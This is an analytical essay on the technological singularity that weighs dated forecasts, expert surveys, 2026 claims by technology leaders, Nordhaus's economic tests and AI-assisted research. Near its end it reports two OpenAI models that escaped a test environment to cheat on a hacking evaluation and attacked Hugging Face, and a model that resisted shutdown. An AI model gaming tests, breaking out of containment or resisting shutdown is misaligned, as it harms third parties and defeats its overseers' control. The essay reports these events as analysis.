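Rejecting the idea of a technological singularity because it came from religion would be an example of what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a belief because of its origin. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. In the 1960s astronomers found the faint radiation that a hot, dense early universe should have left behind, and the resemblance to Genesis was no longer a reason to doubt the theory.

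The origins of a belief do matter when people hold it only because others say so. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that some danger is real, and then hears an expert warn of it. If experts are four times as likely to give that warning when the danger is real as when it is not, she should raise her estimate to about 17 per cent. If she then learns that this expert would have given the warning either way, out of faith or for money, the warning is no longer evidence, and she should return to 5 per cent. She should not go lower, because the expert's motives are not evidence against the danger.

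Showing that singularitarians resemble a sect does not show that governments can ignore what they say. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) states that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For a large enough danger, even a 5 per cent chance is high. Price thinks that well-qualified commentators on AI often forget this. However, anyone can invent a terrible disaster and give it a small chance, so people still have to examine the reasons for taking a particular danger seriously.

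The criticism works best against claims that have no independent argument behind them, such as Kurzweil's belief that enhanced minds would look after ordinary people, which trends in computing do not support. It is least effective against Good's feedback loop or the argument from indifference, which anyone can check without knowing who proposed them. Grba does try to test the argument from indifference, objecting that a program built to pursue a fixed goal would not adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But in Bostrom's argument power is only a means to the goal, so the objection does not address what he claims.

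Eden thought that attacks on believers had done practical harm by giving the public the largely false impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered, when their real disagreements were about subtler questions. His evidence was rather weak. He reported that nobody at his conference sessions had argued for ignoring the risks of AI, but people who think a subject is worthless seldom go to conferences about it. His complaint that critics attacked the plots of films was better founded.

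Eden and his co-editors included the religious criticism in their own collection, printing Proudfoot's essay and the one on fideism alongside essays by believers. Eden was less welcoming in his report for policy makers, where he wrote that the issues were too important to leave to "academics & experts", or to "pundits, amateurs, and opinionated philistines".

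## How the predictions have turned out

People who hope for the singularity, people who fear it and people who call it a fantasy have all made dated forecasts. Once the date has passed, anyone can check whether a forecast was right, whatever the forecaster's motives, and can judge all three groups by the same standard.

The earliest predicted dates were wrong. In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote the same year that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

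### Vinge's window

Vinge knew about such failures, and his 1993 paper mentioned that the writer Charles Platt had complained of AI enthusiasts making similar claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Nobody built it before 2005, and the later date is still four years away.

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Chips would become too complicated to design, and hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". The speed of single processors did stall in the mid-2000s, but engineers made many processors work side by side, and computing kept getting cheaper. Vinge had based his dates largely on the hardware trend, so he was right about his main premise, though that doesn't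 establish whether enough hardware will lead to superhuman intelligence by 2030.

### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil's two best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, are also still to come. But his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for 2009 and 2019, and other people have scored them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) closely examined the book as one of five cases. A small group of volunteers made 531 judgements of 172 statements about 2009. For 2019, 34 volunteers judged statements from a list of 105, and 24 of the volunteers completed the list.

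| Volunteers' judgement | Statements about 2009 | Statements about 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

The volunteers found 42 per cent of the predictions true or weakly true, but Kurzweil rated himself much higher. In 2010 he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, a total of 86 per cent.

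Part of the gap may come from how Kurzweil worded his predictions. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the write-up of the 2009 results, pointed out that readers who misunderstand a prediction usually end up judging a false version of it, which unfairly lowers the score. Vague predictions unfairly raise the score when readers are generous. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argued that many of his predictions had so many loopholes that hardly anything could refute them.

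The volunteers all agreed that five of the statements about 2019 were false, and all five were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing sense of touch. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. They also gave a high rating to Kurzweil's prediction of strong encryption alongside constant political argument about privacy, which was far from obvious in 1999.

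Many of Kurzweil's false predictions may only be early, and most would stay true once they came true, so his score should rise with time. It can also rise by luck. He expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019, which happened a year late because of a pandemic. His record is a reason for caution about his 2029 date, but it does not give a probability. He did worse at twenty years than at ten, and 2029 was thirty years away when he wrote, but a poor record on virtual reality headsets is weak evidence about AI.

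### What sceptics said machines would not do

Sceptics have given dates less often. The 2009 AAAI panel gave none, and Allen and Greaves claimed only that the singularity would not come by 2045. Three other sceptics made more specific predictions.

The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges hold typed conversations with a computer and with people and try to tell which is which. The bet has strict terms, with two-hour interviews, and is still open.

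On 1 January 2018, Brooks, the roboticist who had written for *IEEE Spectrum*'s issue on the singularity, published a list of dated predictions running to 2050. He scores them every New Year's Day, as he explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a big American city would let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points freely, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, though its staff can advise a car that gets stuck. He also predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and nobody has built one yet.

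In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to follow a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of code without bugs from a plain description, or turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. The prediction about cooking still looks likely to hold. The one about proofs looks much less likely to, since AI systems now write machine-checkable proofs of new results. Marcus also misjudged AI's progress in mathematics more generally. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's breakthroughs in the subject, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

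Until the deadlines pass, counting only settled claims unfairly favours the enthusiasts. If the predicted event happens early, it proves "by 2029" right and "not before 2032" wrong. If it doesn't happen, the enthusiast isn't proved wrong until the end of 2029, and the sceptic isn't proved right until 2032. On claims whose dates have passed, such as Good's and Simon's, the sceptics of the time were right.

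### Scoring forecasts of disaster

People who warned of disaster also made poor early predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky argued that powerful nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would by default wipe people out. Two years later he expected his own institute's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so the record of such forecasts can contain only failures and open dates. It is therefore fairer to score the steps that the forecaster expected along the way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has two endings, and AI wipes out humanity in one of them. It can be scored this way because it gives figures for many of the steps.

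Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February that progress on their quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July put it at about 75 per cent. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would happen between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push the dates back, leaving aside any help from AI with the research.

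This is a good result by the standards of the older forecasts, although it is a self-assessment. The steps that could be scored were mostly about test results and money. The claim that makes the scenario frightening, that people would lose control of the AI systems, cannot yet be scored.

### What the experts expected

In 1972 the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines ultimately taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial. At a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 41 per cent of 123 voters said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said doing so would take more than 50 years.

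Both polls appear in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports their own survey of 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in their questions because it would have linked the survey to a particular group. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

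AI Impacts, a research group in California, used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence in its later surveys, requiring that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these surveys. The table gives the year by which respondents thought the chance of such machines existing would reach 50 per cent.

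| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Year of even odds | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 28 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |

The predicted date hardly changed in six years, then became 13 years earlier in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT. During those six years, a 2019 survey repeated the question to 49 people who had answered it in 2016. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), their predicted date seemed to move later, from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

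The wording of a question can change forecasts considerably. In the 2023 survey, some people gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a certain probability, and others gave its probability by a certain year. The first group put it 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. When AI Impacts asked about machines taking over all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues also mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

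Low response rates are a smaller problem than they look. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares its survey's 15 per cent response rate with a rival's 4 per cent, and describes its efforts to avoid hearing only from people with strong views. The mix of respondents matters at least as much. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18 per cent, but the most-cited AI researchers put it at only 8 per cent. In the 2023 survey, the average estimate for outcomes as bad as extinction was 9 per cent, and the median was 5 per cent. About two-thirds of its respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

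Researchers have brought forward their forecasts of human-level AI by 14 years, but their views on an intelligence explosion have barely changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked them about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technical progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer each time was that this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. In all three surveys, the median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching their level was 10 per cent. The median chance that this would happen within thirty years was 50 per cent in 2016 and 60 per cent in the two later surveys.

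The newest survey with full figures, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), dates from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all their desk work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events, said 2047. The 2050 date assumes that AGI comes this century. Including the 20 per cent chance that it does not, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent.

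The same experts gave an 11 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would change society on a scale comparable to the rise of humans. Such a change is close to what Vinge meant by the singularity, which he compared to the rise of human life on Earth.

An even newer survey suggests growing unease. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35 per cent said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent preferred faster progress. The questions differ, so wording may again explain some of the change.

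### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The predictions in long-range surveys can't be checked for decades, but forecasters have also predicted test scores and revenue a year or two ahead. Todd, a writer on AI who had made forecasts of his own, scored 18 months of these shorter-range predictions in October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still guessed too low. The heads of AI companies were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and only slightly. Advances they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

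| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Experts: even odds of 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median expert: 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task done with 80% success, in hours of expert work | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
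| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the programming forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The largest miss was in mathematics. Researchers in the 2023 survey thought it would take 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. By December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers expected this in about 2054, slightly later. According to Todd, an AI seems to have solved one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Alpöge and Claude proved another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. Experts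 had also disagreed widely in a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A quarter of them gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving such a problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent.

Todd's "almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a group who forecast that year's test scores, and their median forecasts were about right. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7. Their clearest mistake was on a test of hacking skills, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Most of them followed AI closely, and they were forecasting only one year ahead. The misses that Todd lists are also not independent, because the same faster trend in AI since 2024 raised scores in both mathematics and programming.

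The optimists do much worse on another scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks high-profile public claims. By August it had settled five, and only one had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would write 90 per cent of code by then. Five claims chosen for their prominence are too few to give a success rate. The Ledger also counts a claim as wrong if it comes true a few months late, whereas Todd considers how late it was. A company head who always predicts advances nine months too early would be marked wrong every time, but would still be a better guide than an expert who predicts them twenty years too late.

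Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on output or employment in the wider economy by now.

### Where the forecasts stand now

Forecasts for human-level AI still differ by decades. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Earlier that year the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In a November essay, "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of what happened in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median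 date for the full automation of work was 2040.

These dates may well move again. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* tracks people who have published several forecasts. In 2025 nearly all who changed their date moved it later, and from January to April 2026 all of them moved it earlier. Both changes followed the news about new AI models. Forecasters who react this strongly to a few months of results are probably giving too little weight to earlier years.

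### Good forecasts and a later break

People who forecast AI test scores accurately will not necessarily be right about the singularity. In the 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI examined, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later, so the results gave no reason to prefer either group's date. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the forecasters' median date for human-level AI was 2030 and that they were about right on the tests, but someone with a median of 2045 could have made the same forecasts for 2025.

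The early years of growth give little evidence of whether it is exponential or will become infinite at a finite date. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and grow at first by 5 per cent a year. One grows exponentially, as e^(*t*/20) after *t* years, and the other as 20/(20 − *t*), which becomes infinite in year 20.

| Years | Exponential growth | Growth with an end date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
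| 5 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 |

After two years the two curves differ by about half a per cent, far less than the error in any measure of AI's abilities. Forecasters using either curve would therefore have excellent records at that point, but those using the wrong one would be badly mistaken later.

Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another either. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less ordinary ones. The same uncertainty applies to human forecasters, because nobody has lived through enough breaks in history to have a record of predicting them.

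The sceptics' mistakes are limited in the same way. Marcus was wrong about mathematics, where a computer can check the answer within hours, but this has little bearing on Pinker's and Kelly's claim that medicine must wait for experiments. Dated forecasts about the feedback loop itself would be a better test, such as how much faster a company's AI research will go in a given year with AI's help than its staff could manage alone. Exponential growth and an intelligence explosion imply different speedups well before either reaches its end.

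## Whether the singularity has begun

In 2026, the heads of several technology companies said that the singularity had begun or was about to. Only two of these statements came with a written definition. One was the August letter to investors from Stripe (2026), a payments company, and the other was Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's lecture to the International Monetary Fund, which he published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

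| Date | Speaker | Words | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Musk | "We have entered the Singularity" | AI passes human intelligence, with no way back |
| May | Hassabis | "in the foothills of the singularity" | A far larger change lies ahead |
| 25 July | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Not defined |
| 19 August | Stripe's founders | "January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" | A sharp turn in long-run business trends |
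| 17 October | Clark | "The singularity is here" | Science moves too fast for people to keep up |
| 22 November | Musk | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | Machines have surpassed people |
| 6 December | Altman | "on the eve of the singularity" | AI is about to invent things that nobody could invent before |

### What the speakers meant

Musk used the word most often and most loosely. Pa Rock's Ramble (2026), a personal blog, dates his first post of the year to 4 January. Three days later, LaPresse (2026) reported a podcast in which he called the singularity a point of no return, at which AI accelerates past human intelligence. The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026) quotes a discussion at Davos later that month in which he expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or in 2027, so by his own definition the singularity had not begun. On 31 January, however,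 he called a new social network for AI agents "the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026).

His claim of 22 November was much stronger, and he seems to have made it in a reply to another X user. According to *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum post relaying a news report, he also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" that day about Tesla's driving software, which he said had become 25 times safer. Very safe driving software is useful, but it is not a superintelligence.

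Hassabis was more careful. *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, dates his remark about the foothills to May and adds that he expected AI to bring change 100 times as large as the industrial revolution. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the same phrase from a Stanford University podcast.

Stripe's founders admitted the term was "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked". They wrote that they had "decided" on 1 January as the starting date and had run the company on that basis. Kahn's version leaves out "decided", which makes a working assumption sound like a finding. The letter also announced Stripe's largest acquisition. Primack and Lawler (2026), who first published it in *Scoop*, took it as a sign that Stripe meant to stay private.

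Altman's two statements contradict each other if he meant them literally, because in July he said the singularity had begun and in December he said it was still about to begin. In June 2025 he had already said that humanity was past the event horizon. The two statements can be reconciled if they were about different things. Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, takes the July remark to be about the feedback loop between AI and the people building it, who already use AI to write software and do research. On this reading, Altman was looking ahead in December to full recursive self-improvement and to models that could invent "nanobots" or space elevators. This reading is charitable, since Altman did not explain the change.

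### Discovery too fast to follow

Clark's definition is the easiest to compare with events. He told the IMF that researchers and novelists had long imagined AI speeding up science and technology until people struggled to keep up. He said 2026 had brought "convincing evidence" that this had started. His examples from mathematics were AI's contributions to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and to several questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In many cases, he said, AI had supplied the central insight.

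Ten days before the lecture, *Fortune* had reported that OpenAI had put 722 mathematical papers online, all produced by an unreleased model. Kahn writes that the papers addressed more than 370 open problems, and that mathematicians expect to spend months, and perhaps years, working out what the proofs say. In November Alpöge and Claude added the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

So people have already fallen behind in mathematics, and Clark's definition is met there. The effects have begun to spread beyond mathematics. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes a joint statement of 5 December in which Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been present in the underlying mathematics, but cryptographers had missed them despite having every reason to look.

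The case is much weaker for science as a whole. Clark mentioned viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, laboratory equipment that AI can operate remotely, and drugs in trials that AI had largely designed. These are real advances, but Pinker and Kelly's point about slow experiments still applies. Sanders cites rentosertib, a lung disease treatment that Insilico Medicine created with AI. Its current trial should enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks. Altman conceded in the December interview that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data scarce.

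Clark also pointed out that research productivity had been falling for half a century. This suggests a better test than a list of examples. If AI has changed the pace of science, researchers in several fields at once should start to get more results for the same effort. Clark offered no such measurement, and most of his claim about science beyond mathematics concerned "the coming years".

### Nordhaus's economic tests

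Economists can look for a singularity in statistics that governments already collect. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) treated it as a steep rise in economic growth and set the threshold at 20 per cent a year, compared with the American economy's normal growth of about 2 per cent.

Cheap computing does not by itself produce such growth. People may love their phones, Nordhaus wrote, but "they cannot eat the electronic output", and firms need labour, energy and materials as well as information. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace these other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, firms respond to better and cheaper computers by using so many more of them that a growing share of all income goes to computers. If it is below 1, that share shrinks however good computers become, and whatever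 remains scarce limits growth.

The standard formula for a constant elasticity shows how much this matters. The table applies it to an economy where information capital (computers, software and the like) starts with a third of all income and workers get the rest. It gives capital's share after the effective quantity of capital per worker has grown a thousandfold or a millionfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share after a thousandfold rise | After a millionfold rise |
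|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 1.25 | 67% | 89% |

If *α* is capital's share, then

growth of output = *α* × growth of effective capital + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour.

As *α* approaches 1, the supply of workers stops limiting growth, and the economy consists almost entirely of computers making computers. Better computers produce more output for each unit of capital, firms invest part of that output in more computers, and the growth rate rises. In an example Nordhaus ran with a fixed number of workers and an elasticity of 1.25, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years, even though technology improves by a steady 10 per cent a year. Wages also soar, because even workers' tiny share of such a large economy is worth a great deal.

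He first looked for signs of this in consumer demand. If shoppers shifted their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, the most rapidly improving industries would come to dominate the economy. American data on 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012 showed a slight shift in the other direction, which slowed growth in consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a shift towards those goods would not have been enough for a singularity, because growth would have risen only to the rate of the fastest industry. Growth can keep rising only if there is substitution in production.

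On the supply side he applied six tests:

| What an approaching singularity should bring | What Nordhaus found in American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | About 1 | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| A rising share of income for capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
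| Capital growing ever faster than output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, though not for computers themselves | Positive |
| Hidden gains showing up in industries that use computers | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus called the two positive results weak. When he extended those trends, they took about 100 years or more to reach rapid growth. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted four of the six predictions in an earlier version of the paper as wrong, whereas the 2017 version has three failures and one ambiguous result. Nordhaus published a journal version in 2021. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

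All of this evidence is older than ChatGPT. Nordhaus measured the elasticity for computers that mostly helped workers, and it could be much higher for systems that do whole jobs. As he pointed out, going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. His tests could also miss an intelligence explosion inside a company's laboratory, which could happen long before capital's share of income changed. A negative result therefore counts against an economic singularity but is little evidence about the other kinds.

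### New firms and total output

Stripe's definition requires much less than 20 per cent growth. Its founders had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", above all in the number of new firms. According to Kahn, Stripe told *Fortune* that from January the number of companies incorporating through Atlas, its product for setting up American companies, more than doubled. It also said that new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year, the biggest jump in its history, and that the median new business of 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

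These changes are large, but Stripe's customers don't represent the whole economy. The letter attributes the fast growth of businesses on Stripe partly to "selection effects", since innovative firms are more likely to choose it. Atlas now handles over a quarter of all incorporations in Delaware, the state where many American companies register, so it may have grown partly by taking business from rivals. National growth is more modest. An analysis of census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which Kahn cites, found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025 and hardly any change in the creation of larger ones. The institute attributes the increase to AI agents, which let one person do work that used to require employees.

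By Stripe's own standard, something did change around the start of 2026, though mainly for people working alone. That change does not seem to justify the term "singularity". A new firm may be a thriving business or a weekend project, and a person who leaves a job to do the same work alone adds a firm without adding output. FT Alphaville, a *Financial Times* blog, asked whether readers should picture corporations as superintelligent beings that improve themselves. It found AI's effect on national productivity and employment "barely visible".

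Clark's lecture included a figure for what a singularity would do to output. American GDP, now a little over $30 trillion, could reach $44 trillion by 2030. According to 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the lecture, this is the most extreme of three scenarios from Anthropic's economists:

| Scenario for 2030, in 2025 prices | American GDP | Gain over the baseline |
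|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $33.5 trillion | – |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% |

The extreme scenario requires growth to average nearly 8 per cent a year from 2025 and reach about 15 per cent by 2030, which is still below Nordhaus's threshold. 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026) reports that Clark made the forecast conditional on continued technical progress. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026), an IMF staff note at the same meetings stressed that the gains would depend on infrastructure and adoption.

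Altman, by contrast, said in December that AI was "massively deflationary" and that GDP might fall while people's lives got much better. If so, even a shrinking economy would not count against his singularity. But statisticians correct GDP for changes in prices, so falling prices alone should not hide a boom. Free or entirely new products are harder for them to value, and Nordhaus's sixth test, which anyone could repeat with data from 2026, could help with these. If AI were making firms far more productive in ways that official figures for the technology industry did not capture, the gains should appear in other industries that use AI.

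### AI research by AI

For Good and for Yudkowsky's third school, the test is whether AI is improving AI. Clark gave the clearest figure on this when he told the IMF that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He did not say whether he meant code per researcher or in total. If he meant the total, part of the increase comes from hiring.

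Producing ten times as much code speeds up research by less than ten times, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes up half of a 10-hour project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 hours. Research then goes 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. If coding took up nine-tenths of the work, research would go about 5.3 times as fast. The rest of the work is choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and judging the results, and it limits the speedup until AI takes it over too.

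Lee and Thompson (2026), in *The five most important debates in AI right now*, make the case that full recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027. They set four conditions:

1. Every few months, AI gets noticeably quicker and more skilled at programming.
2. It can handle open-ended problems, such as finding out why an upgrade failed, as well as narrow ones, such as fixing a known bug.
3. Engineers delegate more and more to it, and the results do not get worse.
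4. Researchers at the leading companies rate its work above that of the best human programmers, and independent evaluators reach the same verdict.

The first condition seems to be met. Clark's lecture partly supports the fourth, since he considers AI more capable than the vast majority of the world's software engineers, though that is a lower standard than surpassing the best of them. Outside agreement is harder to find. METR found in November that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but that threshold is well short of full automation. The second and third conditions concern the part of the work that is not measured by counting code. Lee and Thompson admit that outsiders do not know what the best models can do, because the companies keep them for internal use. That is a good reason for outsiders to be unsure, but it does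 not make self-improvement more likely.

The strongest evidence that AI self-improvement still depends on people comes from those trying to automate it. In December Altman described the day when "we push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) as still to come. In August, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues were leaving to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to speed up machine-learning research and eventually automate it. Their plan suggests that nobody has automated this research yet.

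In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney rejected Altman's July claim, partly because a language model's internal numbers are fixed once training ends, so it learns nothing lasting from what it does. To make a smarter model, people have to start another training run with new data and tens of thousands of chips. AI can write code or generate data for the next model, but people always run the process.

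Riemer and Peter describe the present loop fairly, but frozen models would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Good's machine only had to design a better successor, so each machine in the series could stay unchanged once built. The important point in their account is that people still decide when to start each round and what to build. If companies handed over those decisions too, the objection would no longer hold, even if the models remained frozen.

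The loop therefore exists only in part. To tell whether it is speeding up enough to run away, researchers would need a record of how much work each equal gain in ability required, and whether AI's help was growing faster than that work. Counts of lines of code do not provide this information.

### Superhuman ability and human control

Musk's November claim fails because a superintelligence would have to surpass people in nearly every field. In July he had made the weaker claim that AI was "already superhuman at many things", which was true and gained further support from AI's work in mathematics that autumn. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus took ten tasks from a bet he had made about what AI would be able to do, and found that it had mastered at most two by the summer. He also noted that some employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly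 hiring again.

Marcus also went through the other common definitions. People have not merged with machines through brain implants, as Kurzweil predicted, and the promised age of abundance has not arrived. He complained that, as far as he knew, none of the company heads had defined the term. This was nearly right at the time. Musk had given a rough definition in January, but Stripe and Clark wrote theirs down only later. Marcus thought Hassabis's term "foothills" was safer. IT之家 reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation.

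Under another definition, the singularity begins when technology escapes human control. Altman's July remark came just after an incident that seemed to fit this definition. To cheat on a test of their hacking skills, two OpenAI models broke out of their closed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) wrote of Altman that it was "easy to see why he might have a point".

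Marcus replied that a person at OpenAI had started the test with the usual safeguards off, and that a physical barrier between the models and the internet would have prevented the attack. Riemer and Peter called the attack a failure of security governance. They are right that OpenAI could have avoided it, but this is only partly reassuring, because companies will keep making mistakes and the models will get better at exploiting them. In September, for example, OpenAI had trouble shutting down another model. Still, people did stop these systems. Clark told the IMF that AI remained under human control, according to 财联社, but warned that only a few years were left to build better safeguards. This is consistent with his claim that the singularity has begun, because his definition concerns keeping up with science and does not require a loss of control.

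### Claims that nobody can test yet

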